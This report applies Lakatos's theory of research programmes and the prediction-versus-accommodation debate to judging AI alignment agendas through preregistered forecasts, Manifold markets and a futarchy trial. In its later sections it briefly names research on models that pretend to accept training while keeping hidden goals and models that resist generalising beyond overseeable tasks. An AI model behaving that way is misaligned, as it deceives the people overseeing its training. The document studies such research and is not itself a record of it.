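# Preregistered predictions as a way to judge research programmes in advance

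## Why research programmes have been judged only with hindsight

A preregistered prediction is a forecast that researchers write down, date and deposit where nobody can alter it, before anyone knows the result. Researchers mostly use such predictions to keep themselves honest in single studies. The predictions might also make it possible to judge a whole line of research early enough for its funders to use the verdict. But in the best-known account of how to judge a line of research, Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, held that people can judge it only in retrospect, sometimes decades later.

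*The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) argues against both Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper had proposed that a theory counts as scientific only if its holder will say in advance which observation would refute it. Lakatos thought that history contradicted this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon, but Newtonians kept working with it. Some of them, like committed Marxists, could not have said what would make them give up their theory. Kuhn had described major changes of theory as something closer to religious conversion, and Lakatos rejected this view too, because it left no way to tell progress from decay. He proposed judging research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share central claims and a plan for developing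 them.

### The parts of a programme

A research programme's central claims are called its hard core. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Members of the programme decide, as a matter of policy, not to count a failed prediction against the hard core.

Scientists can keep a programme's hard core after a failed prediction without breaking any rule of logic, because the hard core predicts nothing by itself. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer also needs assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, how the telescope behaves and how many other bodies are pulling on the planet. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, it follows only that the hard core or at least one of these auxiliary assumptions is false. The astronomer revises one of the auxiliary assumptions, which Lakatos collectively called the protective belt.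 One permitted revision is to suppose that there is an unknown planet and calculate its mass and position, which is how astronomers found Neptune.

The protective belt can shield a programme's hard core from refutation for a very long time, and sometimes rightly. The hard core of a nineteenth-century programme named after the chemist William Prout was the claim that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, but this refuted the claim only if their chlorine was pure, and they judged its purity by another theory, about what chemical purification leaves behind. Prout's supporters could attack that theory instead, and according to Lakatos they eventually won.

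A programme also has a plan, the positive heuristic, which its members use to decide what to work on next and roughly how to build and repair the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. A fixed sun violated his own third law, so he let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, attracted by the sun but not by each other, and later replaced the points with balls. Lakatos stresses that no awkward observation prompted these changes. Newton used the plan to decide which falsehood to remove next. He already knew that his early models were false, so someone who checked them against the sky would have learned very little.

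### The two tests of progress

Lakatos accepted that a programme can survive anything if its members may always blame the belt, but he wanted standards for the revisions that keep it alive. He considered a series of theories in which each one revises the belt of the last to deal with some anomaly, while keeping whatever earlier content still stands. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory also predicts some new fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A programme that passes both tests is progressive, and any other is degenerating.

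Under this standard, each revision of a programme has to predict something new, but the programme's new predictions need to be confirmed only now and then, and it can progress even though each theory in it fails somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that novelty is partly a matter of comparison, so a programme gets no credit for predicting what rival programmes already predict or most people already expect. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition of novelty.

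Lakatos's favourite example is Halley's comet. In Newton's day the popular view was that comets were warnings from an angry God, and a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they moved in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets travel in ellipses and therefore come back. Edmond Halley took observations of a short stretch of one comet's path, worked out the ellipse and predicted the comet's return. In Lakatos's telling, Halley predicted the time to the minute, seventy-two years ahead, and the comet returned on time after both he and Newton had died. In fact, Halley's published forecast gave only a year, and the comet's period is nearer seventy-six years. Even this less precise prediction was novel, because neither rival view gave any reason to expect a return on schedule, and the comet's return confirmed it.

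As a contrast, Lakatos used Marxism, which he had served as a young official in Hungary and later rejected. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When it came in Russia instead, they explained the failed prediction afterwards, but in Lakatos's judgement their explanation led to no successful new prediction.

Lakatos wrote that anyone who understands a theory can check at once, by logic, whether it makes a new prediction, but that finding out whether the prediction is true "may take an indefinite time". Later in the same essay he partly withdrew the first claim, because people may not recognise a prediction as new until long afterwards. For decades the kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, seemed only to redescribe what physicists already knew. It turned out to be a discovery about atoms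 when, in 1905, it yielded an account of Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid.

### No instant rationality

Lakatos used the phrase "instant rationality" for the hope that a method could let scientists judge theories immediately. He found this hope in most theories of knowledge. Some philosophers wanted proof before publication, others wanted a formula for turning evidence into a probability, and those who held a simpler version of Popper's view wanted at least to reject a theory as soon as an experiment contradicted it. Lakatos thought all of them were mistaken, because a losing programme may recover and an experiment that seems to settle a dispute may later turn out to support the other side.

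Lakatos claimed that no experiment can decide between rival theories at the time scientists perform it. They call an experiment crucial only "with long hindsight", once one programme has explained the result in a way that leads to further discoveries and the other has failed to. If the losing programme finds such an explanation a few years later, the experiment no longer counts as crucial. Astronomers accepted an oddity in the orbit of Mercury as an anomaly for Newton's theory eighty-five years before they counted it as a refutation. They changed their judgement because Einstein's theory could explain the oddity, not because the measurements had become more damning.

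The case Lakatos traced most closely is beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. The electrons came out with a continuous spread of energies, and some energy seemed to be missing. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the law of energy conservation. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carries off the difference. According to Lakatos, most leading physicists of those years thought the conservation laws fail inside the nucleus, and Bohr still thought they might in 1932. When a new experiment seemed to favour the sceptics in 1936, Paul Dirac made fun of the neutrino, but Bohr had by then changed sides and defended it. Lakatos thought Bohr had switched too early by any fair reading of the evidence, and that later developments spared him a humiliation.

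Lakatos's own school once judged a research programme too soon. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, applied the scheme to research on differences between groups in IQ scores. Urbach concluded that the programme that explained them by environment was degenerating, compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next, among people whose genes had not changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the supposedly degenerate programme ahead. Lakatos's scheme allows for such reversals, but this one shows the risk of judging a programme early.

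### Feyerabend's objection and the public score

If a declining programme may always recover, it is unclear when researchers must abandon it. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and chief opponent, based his objection on this problem. As Lakatos quotes him, the standards "have practical force only if they are combined with a time limit". But a time limit would make researchers abandon some programmes that were about to recover, which is the mistake Lakatos had charged Popper with. A limit of twenty years, for example, would have ended work on the kinetic theory. Without a limit the rule forbids nothing, and Feyerabend called such standards verbal ornaments. Kuhn similarly objected that Lakatos had told researchers nothing unless he gave criteria they could use at the time.

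Lakatos replied that both men had confused appraisal with advice. He meant his standards for judging how a programme has done so far, and they leave a scientist free to stay with a losing programme, even after a rival has overtaken it. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," Lakatos wrote, so long as the player does not deceive himself about the risk. But the scientist may not deny the programme's poor record, so Lakatos made one firm demand, that the scores of rival programmes be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

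Feyerabend objected to Lakatos's rule. *For and Against Method*, the volume of the two men's letters and lectures, includes an invented dialogue in which Motterlini paraphrases their writings. In it, Feyerabend compares the rule to one that lets a thief steal as much as he likes and be praised for honesty, provided that he admits to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to the dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as still open. Lakatos also wanted research foundations to refuse money to degenerating programmes, which made his position harder to defend because it sounds like advice.

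The objection seems right as a complaint about rules for scientists, because a score that obliges nobody to stop gives a scientist no rule for when to stop. It has less force against using the score to inform other people. Someone choosing between two programmes can use an accurate record of what each predicted and what then happened, even if the record compels no particular choice. This assumes that past success is some guide to future success, and Lakatos admitted that his method needs some such principle from outside. It also assumes that the record is accurate, but Lakatos did not say who should keep the score or how anyone would establish afterwards what a programme had predicted.

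### Slow evidence and bad records

One reason verdicts on research programmes come late is that the evidence has not yet arrived. Halley's prediction was clear and public, but no one could test it until the comet was due to return. Better records of predictions in 1974 would not have changed Urbach's verdict on the IQ debate either, because Flynn did not publish the data that overturned it until 1987.

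The other reason is that people lose track of who expected what. Psychologists call part of this hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was and to remember having expected it. For example, Lakatos quotes a popular account of beta decay from 1959 in which physicists choose the neutrino "after only the briefest vacillation". The account leaves out the years in which most of the leading figures leaned the other way. A reader would conclude that the neutrino had seemed the likely answer all along, and would badly misjudge how much its success should count. Lakatos's own account of Halley, in which Halley predicts to the minute that a comet will return in seventy-two years, is a milder case of the same problem.

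Some of the rewriting is deliberate. Lakatos held that the content of a programme, as well as its success, is often visible only with hindsight, and he recommended that historians reconstruct it. For example, Bohr may never have thought of electron spin when he proposed his model of the atom in 1913, but Lakatos wanted it included in Bohr's programme because it fits the original outline so naturally. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, a self-published essay, objects that such reconstruction needs clear rules to prevent arbitrary selection, but offers none. Reconstruction would also make a score unreliable, since a programme could get credit for predictions that none of its members made. Still, Lakatos was right that a plan can contain more than its author sees, and a record of only what people wrote down at the time will miss that extra content.

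Researchers can avoid losing track of what they predicted by recording it in advance. The standard way to do this is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated, unalterable statement of their predictions or analysis plans before they know the results. Later readers can then compare what the researchers expected with what they found, without relying on anyone's memory. Preregistration does not show whether a prediction was bold, because researchers can also register predictions that everyone already expects to come true.

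In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score them when the answers are known. If the entrants include a research programme's rivals and informed outsiders, their forecasts show how surprising the programme's prediction was before the event. This is close to what Lakatos meant by novelty, and historians otherwise have to guess at it.

For the purposes of this report, an early verdict on a research programme would be most valuable in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. An alignment agenda resembles a research programme in Lakatos's sense because it is a line of research with its own assumptions and methods. Some of those assumptions are about systems that nobody has built yet, and funders have to choose between agendas before there can be any evidence about those systems.

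For them, slow evidence is the bigger problem, and it is much less clear that advance records help with it. They might, because people who have to date a prediction have a reason to look for consequences of their view that someone can check next year, instead of waiting for distant ones. Lakatos would have been wary, because he thought that a young programme may need decades of theoretical work before it reaches its first new facts. He called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to read its early versions as strict, refutable claims. Newton's first model had one planet and a sun that could not move. A dated prediction from it would have tested those simplifications and given almost no evidence about the law of gravitation.

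## What a prediction proves when it comes before the result

The case for registering predictions depends partly on whether a correct prediction is better evidence than an equally good explanation produced afterwards. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1840s. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the debate as ongoing. Philosophers now use "predictivism" for the view that predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means building the theory to fit the result.

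### Three views of novelty

The new facts that Popper and Lakatos asked for had temporal novelty, meaning that nobody knew them when the theorist constructed the theory. On this view, a fact's support for a theory depends partly on when the fact became known. But physicists have often ignored the date. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, points out that they counted Brownian motion as strong support for the molecular theory even though it was familiar long before Einstein explained it. John Worrall, a philosopher of Lakatos's school, asked "why on earth should it matter" whether the evidence or the theory came first.

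Worrall and his colleague Elie Zahar proposed use-novelty instead. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. They reasoned that a fact used to build a theory could never have counted against it, however wrong the theory was. But to apply this test, a critic has to find out how the theorist worked, which is often hard. Worrall and the American philosopher Ronald Giere both studied Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light but disagreed about whether the known diffraction pattern at a straight edge was use-novel for it.

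A third view is that support for a theory depends only on its logical relation to the evidence and on background knowledge. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before looking at the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that the hypothesis's extra credibility comes from this reason.

Keynes's side is clearly right in some simple cases. Colin Howson imagines drawing many tickets from an urn, counting the black ones, and concluding that about the same proportion of all the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well, so evidence can sometimes support a theory built to fit it.

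The logical view also has a problem, which Clark Glymour raised about Einstein and the orbit of Mercury. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the probability of a theory T after evidence e is P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e). Weinstein (2022) applies the rule to this case in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*. Einstein already knew the facts about Mercury in 1915, so P(e) and P(e given T) were both 1. The formula then leaves P(T) unchanged, as if Mercury's orbit had given the theory no support. Howson's remedy is to use the probabilities people would have held if they had not known e. That seems right, though it brings back the guesswork that advance forecasts would avoid.

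### Fitting that outsiders cannot see

The best argument for checking whether a prediction came before the result is the risk of overfitting. Real data contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit those errors along with the underlying pattern. It will then match the old data closely but predict new data badly. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting.

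They measure the danger with a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It estimates how well a model will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data when its parameters are set to fit best, then subtracting the number of parameters. Suppose a model with three parameters scores −50 on fit and one with ten scores −46. The second fits better, but subtracting the parameters gives −53 and −56, so the first should predict better.

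Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory on half of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she builds hers. If outsiders can inspect both theories and work out their scores, they learn nothing more from knowing that only Penny made predictions. If they can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but the close fit between Annie's theory and the data gives them no such assurance about her.

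Patrick Maher makes a similar point with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction of the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so even someone who thought a reliable method of prediction very unlikely should now believe that this person has one. But Marc Lange noticed that the difference between the two people almost disappears if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Anyone can then see the pattern, so it matters little whether a person saw the tosses before giving the results. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) concludes that Maher has found no way in which the order of theory and evidence matters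 in itself.

Mayo would drop the novelty requirement and ask whether the test was severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. Her example is the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, all of them after the first news reports, and their claims were worth little because anyone could have made them. Investigators also built their hypothesis from known evidence. They found an identification number on a piece of the van that had carried the bomb and traced the man who had rented it. But the number would have been very unlikely to lead to him if he had had nothing to do with the van.

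Mayo is right that a prediction's date matters only as a sign of how severe the test was, but it is a useful sign when outsiders can't inspect the procedure. The encyclopedia describes a study of infant care that compared so many childhood experiences with so many later traits that some strong correlations were bound to turn up by chance. A reader who saw only the strongest one, with a plausible theory attached, could not tell how many others the researchers had looked at, but would not need to know if the researchers had predicted that correlation in advance.

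Alignment agendas are more like the infant study than the urn. Their claims are mostly verbal, so there is no agreed way to count the adjustable parts or subtract a penalty for them. An outsider can hardly check a claim that an agenda would have predicted a new result, so evidence that the prediction was recorded beforehand should count for more in this field than in physics.

### Mercury and the bending of light

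Einstein's general theory of relativity explained one known fact and predicted another before anyone had observed it. Astronomers had long known that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, more than the pull of the other planets accounts for (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein derived a figure of 43 from his theory. The theory also implied that starlight passing close to the sun bends by about 1.7 seconds of arc. British astronomers first measured this bending during the eclipse of 1919.

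If it matters in itself that a prediction comes before the result, physicists should have given the eclipse more weight than Mercury's orbit, which was already known. The historian Stephen Brush (1999) reports in *Why was Relativity Accepted?* that most of them gave the two results equal weight in the first two or three years after the eclipse. Over the next couple of decades, the experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation drew on a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave the theory extra credit for predicting light bending in advance.

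Brush even saw a reason to trust the light-bending prediction less than Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain the orbit with Newton's theory and had managed it only with implausible special assumptions. They had hardly begun on light bending, so in 1919 another theory might still have turned up that explained it equally well. Einstein's supporters couldn't plausibly rule that out for about ten years. Brush thinks a successful prediction mainly brings publicity, though he allows that it can also make scientists do an experiment sooner and take seriously a theory they might have ignored.

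It is less clear whether Mercury was use-novel. Zahar thought it was, but Einstein had hoped as early as 1907 to explain the anomaly. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a manuscript, unknown to historians until the late 1980s, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory on Mercury in 1913. The draft accounted for only 18 seconds of arc. Einstein kept quiet about this and kept working on the draft for two years. When he dropped it in 1915, he gave the 18-second result as one of his reasons. So he used Mercury to reject a theory, although the final theory had no constant that he could have adjusted to produce 43 seconds.

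Weinstein notes that the same draft gave 0.83 seconds of arc for the bending of light, about half the later figure. If astronomers had measured the effect in 1914, Einstein's published prediction would have failed, and his figure of 1.7 seconds a year later would have been an explanation after the fact. The finished theory would probably have deserved just as much credit.

Brush's findings are strong evidence against the idea that dates matter in themselves, at least as a description of what physicists do, though he admits that the comparison isn't quite fair because the two sets of data differed in quality. The findings are much weaker evidence against the argument from overfitting. Physicists could follow Einstein's derivation and see that he had nothing to adjust, so they had little need of the date to rule out overfitting.

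### The arithmetic of a hit

How much a correct prediction should change anyone's mind depends on what the rival views predicted. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.8 if an alignment agenda is right and 0.2 if its rivals are right. If the outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A funder who had given the agenda a 20 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, should multiply those odds by 4, which makes them even.

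If three such predictions about unrelated matters all come true, the ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the same funder's confidence in the agenda would rise from 20 per cent to about 94 per cent. A miss counts just as much in the other direction, because its probability is 0.2 if the agenda is right and 0.8 if the rivals are right. Two hits and a miss therefore leave a ratio of 4. Even if the agenda is right, all three predictions would come true only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), compared with less than once in a hundred times if the rivals are right (0.2³ = 0.008).

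Predictions about the same AI system or trend are rarely independent. Suppose that after the first hit, the probability of each remaining outcome rises to 0.9 under the agenda and 0.6 under its rivals. The second and third hits then have a ratio of only 1.5 each, and the combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9. If the three questions are the same question in different words, the combined ratio stays at 4.

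If the rivals had also assigned the outcome a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 1, and the successful prediction gives no reason to prefer the agenda to them, however early the prediction was registered. The ratio also covers only the rivals that somebody considered. Brush (2010) warns in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that some other hypothesis might have led to the same successful prediction. If such a rival turns up later and also assigns the outcome a probability of 0.8, the result is no evidence for the agenda over that rival.

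None of these calculations depends on when the prediction was made, and to that extent Keynes was right. The date matters because it makes the 0.8 and the 0.2 believable. Once the outcome is known, the agenda's members can say they would have given it a probability of 0.8, and so can their rivals. If both sides would have said this about any outcome, their statements are not evidence for either.

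### What the date certifies

A dated prediction shows that nobody fitted it to the result, provided that the result was unknown at the time. Observers can still fit the result to the prediction. Brush quotes a physicist who called the 1919 eclipse work "a model of how not to do an experiment", because the astronomers seemed determined to prove Einstein right. They threw out one set of photographs that conflicted with his prediction, because they said the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends that decision, and others have questioned it.

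The date also does not show that the prediction followed from the programme's hard core. In his later work, Worrall separates a theory's core from the details that scientists fill in from data. The core of the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from a pattern of light and dark bands, but the pattern supports that value only if there is already independent reason to think that light is a wave. A registered prediction can similarly depend on filled-in details. It may even depend on false ones. Some philosophers argue that the astronomers who predicted Neptune relied on assumptions that turned out to be entirely wrong.

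Suppose an agenda's hard core is that large AI models develop goals of their own, and its members predict, at 0.8, that next year's models will fail a certain honesty test. They may have reasoned from the hard core, or they may have noticed that this year's models failed a similar test. If they would have said 0.7 without believing the hard core, a correct prediction supports the hard core by a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. The ratio against the rivals is still 4, but most of it reflects closer attention to recent tests.

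## What has been proposed and tried in AI alignment

People who work on AI alignment make many forecasts, mostly about how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that these forecasts hardly helped him decide what to work on. He had looked through Manifold, a prediction market where anyone can write a question and other people bet play money on the answer. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share works as a probability. Wentworth found many versions of the same question, when AI will become very capable, and almost nothing else relevant to alignment.

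Wentworth had questions whose answers would have changed his plans. He wanted to know which recent papers on the inner workings of neural networks would still look correct and valuable in a year or two, and whether certain abstract mathematics would ever apply to real systems. He also wondered whether someone else would prove a particular conjecture if he left it alone. Most of these questions were about what he would later wish he had studied or dropped sooner. He thought there was a shortage of good questions, not of good forecasters, and advised anyone who wanted to help to start by imagining a researcher's or grantmaker's working day.

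A forecast passes Wentworth's test if some possible answer would change a decision. Suppose a student would work on the same method whether the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is 30 per cent or 70 per cent. Even a perfect forecast of the date would then not help the student choose a method, but a forecast that the method will fail on larger models might. Dates matter somewhat more to funders, because an agenda that needs twenty years is worth less if human-level AI is only five years away. But a date forecast still doesn't show which of two five-year agendas is better.

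### Betting on one person's opinion

Wentworth hoped a newcomer who expected to stay in the field would list questions about how important each line of work would look in a few years, promise to answer them, and let others bet on the answers. A commenter who goes by tailcalled did this in October 2022 by opening markets on Manifold on whether he would think, by 20 October 2026, that each of several agendas had "achieved something important". He later added a market on a newer agenda, Belief State Geometry. Wentworth had also suggested narrower questions, such as how useful an agenda would be to later work, but tailcalled could open only five markets for free.

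| Agenda | Central idea | Price, June 2026 | Traders | Play money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief State Geometry | A network trained to predict sequences represents its uncertainty in a geometric pattern that theorists can calculate | 24% | 24 | 3,000 |
| Brain-Like AGI | Future AI may learn as the brain does, so the brain's innate drives are a guide to controlling it | 22% | 20 | 10,000 |
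| Shard Theory | Training gives a system many drives that depend on context, instead of one goal | 14% | 22 | 4,000 |
| Natural Abstractions | Any good learner will settle on the same simple concepts | 13% | 31 | 8,000 |
| Infrabayesianism | A theory of rational choice for agents that cannot model the whole world | 10% | 22 | 4,000 |

All five markets were still open in June, four months before the deadline, so their prices show only what traders expected tailcalled to decide.

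Tailcalled explained how he would judge the market *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved something important*. He would look for important good results since the market opened, and would probably ask researchers he respected, such as Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, for advice. Wentworth started the Natural Abstractions agenda and Byrnes leads the work on Brain-Like AGI, so tailcalled might take advice from the people he was judging. He was open about his own starting view, which was that Natural Abstractions had produced no real news for about half a year and that researchers would probably have to change the structure of neural networks before they could extract the concepts, which would count against the idea that the concepts are natural.

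One trader asked what would happen if the agenda's researchers moved on to something else. tailcalled replied that pointing to a good new direction would count as an important achievement, but that he might not count a change unrelated to the programme. This is a sensible view of research, but an agenda could then get a YES because its hard core had failed in an instructive way. A verdict under this rule therefore doesn't show whether the programme's new predictions came true, which was Lakatos's test.

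Traders also had little reason to work hard on their forecasts. One had put up extra play money to attract others, got almost no response, and considered pushing the price to an extreme to see whether anyone was paying attention. Another considered a large bet on NO but first wanted to talk to tailcalled about his current feelings. In September 2024 the Natural Abstractions market stood at 27 per cent with 29 traders. By June 2026 the price had halved and only two more people had joined. The price may have fallen partly because the deadline was closer.

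These prices are hard to trace back to the claims behind an agenda. Suppose the hard core of Shard Theory has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and that tailcalled would say YES with probability 0.3 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The price should then be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, which was the price in June. But 0.14 is also the correct price if the hard core is almost certainly right and tailcalled would say YES with probability 0.14 either way. A YES has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the hard core in the first case and 1 in the second. Nobody recorded the two conditional probabilities, so a funder can't tell how much tailcalled's October decision should count.

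The general record of prediction markets does not solve this problem. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, including Manifold. Overall, events that forecasters put at 20 per cent happened about 20 per cent of the time, although the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration over a million questions is little evidence that five thinly traded ones are accurate. Calibration also does not show that forecasts can tell agendas apart. If about 15 per cent of agendas succeed, a forecaster who gave every agenda 15 per cent would be well calibrated but would not help funders choose between them.

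These markets still come closer than most to what Wentworth wanted. A researcher who shares tailcalled's taste could use them to decide what to read. A person can also recognise an important result that a count of papers would miss. A funder would need more than one judge, and would want each to write down beforehand what kind of result would count.

### When the team dissolves first

Another Manifold market drew many more traders and was settled, but the outcome had little to do with research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, 163 traders bet on whether the public would know of such a breakthrough before 2027.

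The market's creator wanted something about as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been for deep learning. One example was finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it so that the model makes a chosen mistake. Another was detecting a language model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and showing when the pretence develops during training. The creator acknowledged that the final judgement would be subjective and promised not to bet.

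The market resolved NO on 17 May 2024, more than two and a half years early, because OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team, which counted as a NO under the market's rules. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's agendas, lists no named successor to the team at OpenAI. But research on the team's ideas continued, and the review lists 2025 papers on weak-to-strong generalisation, a method the team introduced in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one.

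The rule about dissolution was reasonable for a bet on a team. For judging a research agenda, it would have been better to cancel the market when the team broke up, or to count results from anyone who continued the same line of research. People can leave a research programme or lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to whether its predictions come true.

### Choosing projects by conditional markets

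Forecasts have also decided which alignment projects went ahead, in a trial described in Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025). Geodesic, a new AI safety organisation, had agreed to mentor student projects in a Cambridge training programme. It had nine proposals, divided among three sets of mentors, and could take one from each group. It opened prediction markets on how well each proposal would do if chosen, and promised to pick the one with the best forecast in each group. The economist Robin Hanson calls this method futarchy. Bets on the chosen projects stand until the results are known, and the organisers cancel the rest.

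Geodesic used five measures of success. Two were about a post on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment work appears. Traders estimated the chance that a project would produce a post within six months that gained at least 50 upvotes in its first month, and the chance that the post would reach 150. The other three were about a paper:

- whether it would be on the preprint server arXiv within nine months
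- if so, whether one of the three top machine-learning conferences would accept it within six months of that
- if so, whether other researchers would cite it at least ten times within a year

Geodesic then took a simple average of the forecasts. A commenter, BoltonBailey, noticed that this could favour the wrong project. Suppose project A has an 80 per cent chance of producing a paper, and the paper, if it appears, has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance and a 50 per cent chance of ten citations. Project B has only a 20 per cent chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to be accepted and get ten citations. B ranks higher, with an average of about 73 (20, 100 and 100) against 60 for A (80, 50 and 50). But A's chance of ending up with an accepted paper is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and B's is 0.2 × 1, or 20 per cent. The average is misleading because the chances of acceptance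 and citations apply only if there is a paper, and they haven't been multiplied by the chance that there is one.

The organiser agreed that B would win but wanted a score that people could work out at a glance. He thought such cases unlikely, because a small team can fairly easily get some paper onto arXiv in nine months. The error does become small with less extreme numbers, but it can still change the winner. A project at 95, 50 and 50 averages 65, and one at 80, 60 and 60 averages about 67, so the second would win. Yet the two are almost equally likely to yield an accepted paper (47.5 and 48 per cent), and the first is more likely to yield any paper at all. Geodesic could have avoided the problem with one extra step, multiplying each project's second and third numbers by its first before averaging. The averages would then be about 63 and 59, and the first project would win.

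JasonB, one of the organisers, later announced the three winners:

- *Goal Crystallisation*, on whether a model that only pretends to accept its training keeps its original goals
- a study of whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities
- *Model organisms resisting generalisation*, on whether models learn which tasks humans can oversee well and refuse to generalise beyond them

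JasonB's public comments up to May 2026 contain no results, and none were due by then. Geodesic counted its deadlines from 1 December 2025, so a project had until June 2026 to produce a post and September 2026 to produce a paper. The last citations may not be counted until September 2027, almost two years after the choice.

Even complete results won't show whether the markets chose well. Geodesic cancelled the markets on the six rejected proposals, so two-thirds of the forecasts can't be checked for accuracy. A trader who thought a low-priced project was underrated also couldn't earn anything from it unless its price rose enough for Geodesic to pick it. One commenter suggested making some of the choices at random, which would have given unpopular projects a chance of being tested. JasonB declined, arguing that the usual distortions shouldn't arise when the options are so alike, the market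 itself determines the choice and the mentors are trading in it. That is a reasonable answer about distorted prices, but random choices would also have allowed a comparison between projects the markets favoured and projects they didn't. An easier way to get part of that comparison would be to record which projects the mentors would have picked without the markets.

The trial is an achievement in that somebody tied a research decision to public forecasts and kept to the result. But all five measures are about publication and attention, so they could not show whether an agenda's central claims are true. A project could disprove the idea it started from and still score perfectly on them, or confirm a surprising prediction and score poorly because few people cite the paper. Another commenter worried that researchers would start seeking upvotes if the method spread.

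### Cheaper forecasts

Since that trial, good forecasts have become much easier to get. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster can answer a question that would never attract traders, such as one about a single assumption in an obscure agenda. If Wentworth was right that good questions were the scarce part in 2022, they must be even scarcer relative to answers in 2026.

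Funders often need conditional forecasts, but the evidence that AI systems can make these well is weaker. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse than the best humans at conditional questions.

A conditional forecast also differs from a causal one. If a funder tends to back agendas that already have strong researchers, "agendas that get this grant usually succeed" can be true even if the grant makes no difference. To study the problem, researchers at the Institute use the strategy game Freeciv, where, unlike in alignment research, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

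Alexander also finds that forecasters, human and AI, have done badly on AI itself. The best of them have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and Alexander lists this among their failures. Some of the experts dispute that this is a general problem. If it is, an agenda that correctly predicts fast progress would look more impressive against these forecasts than it should.

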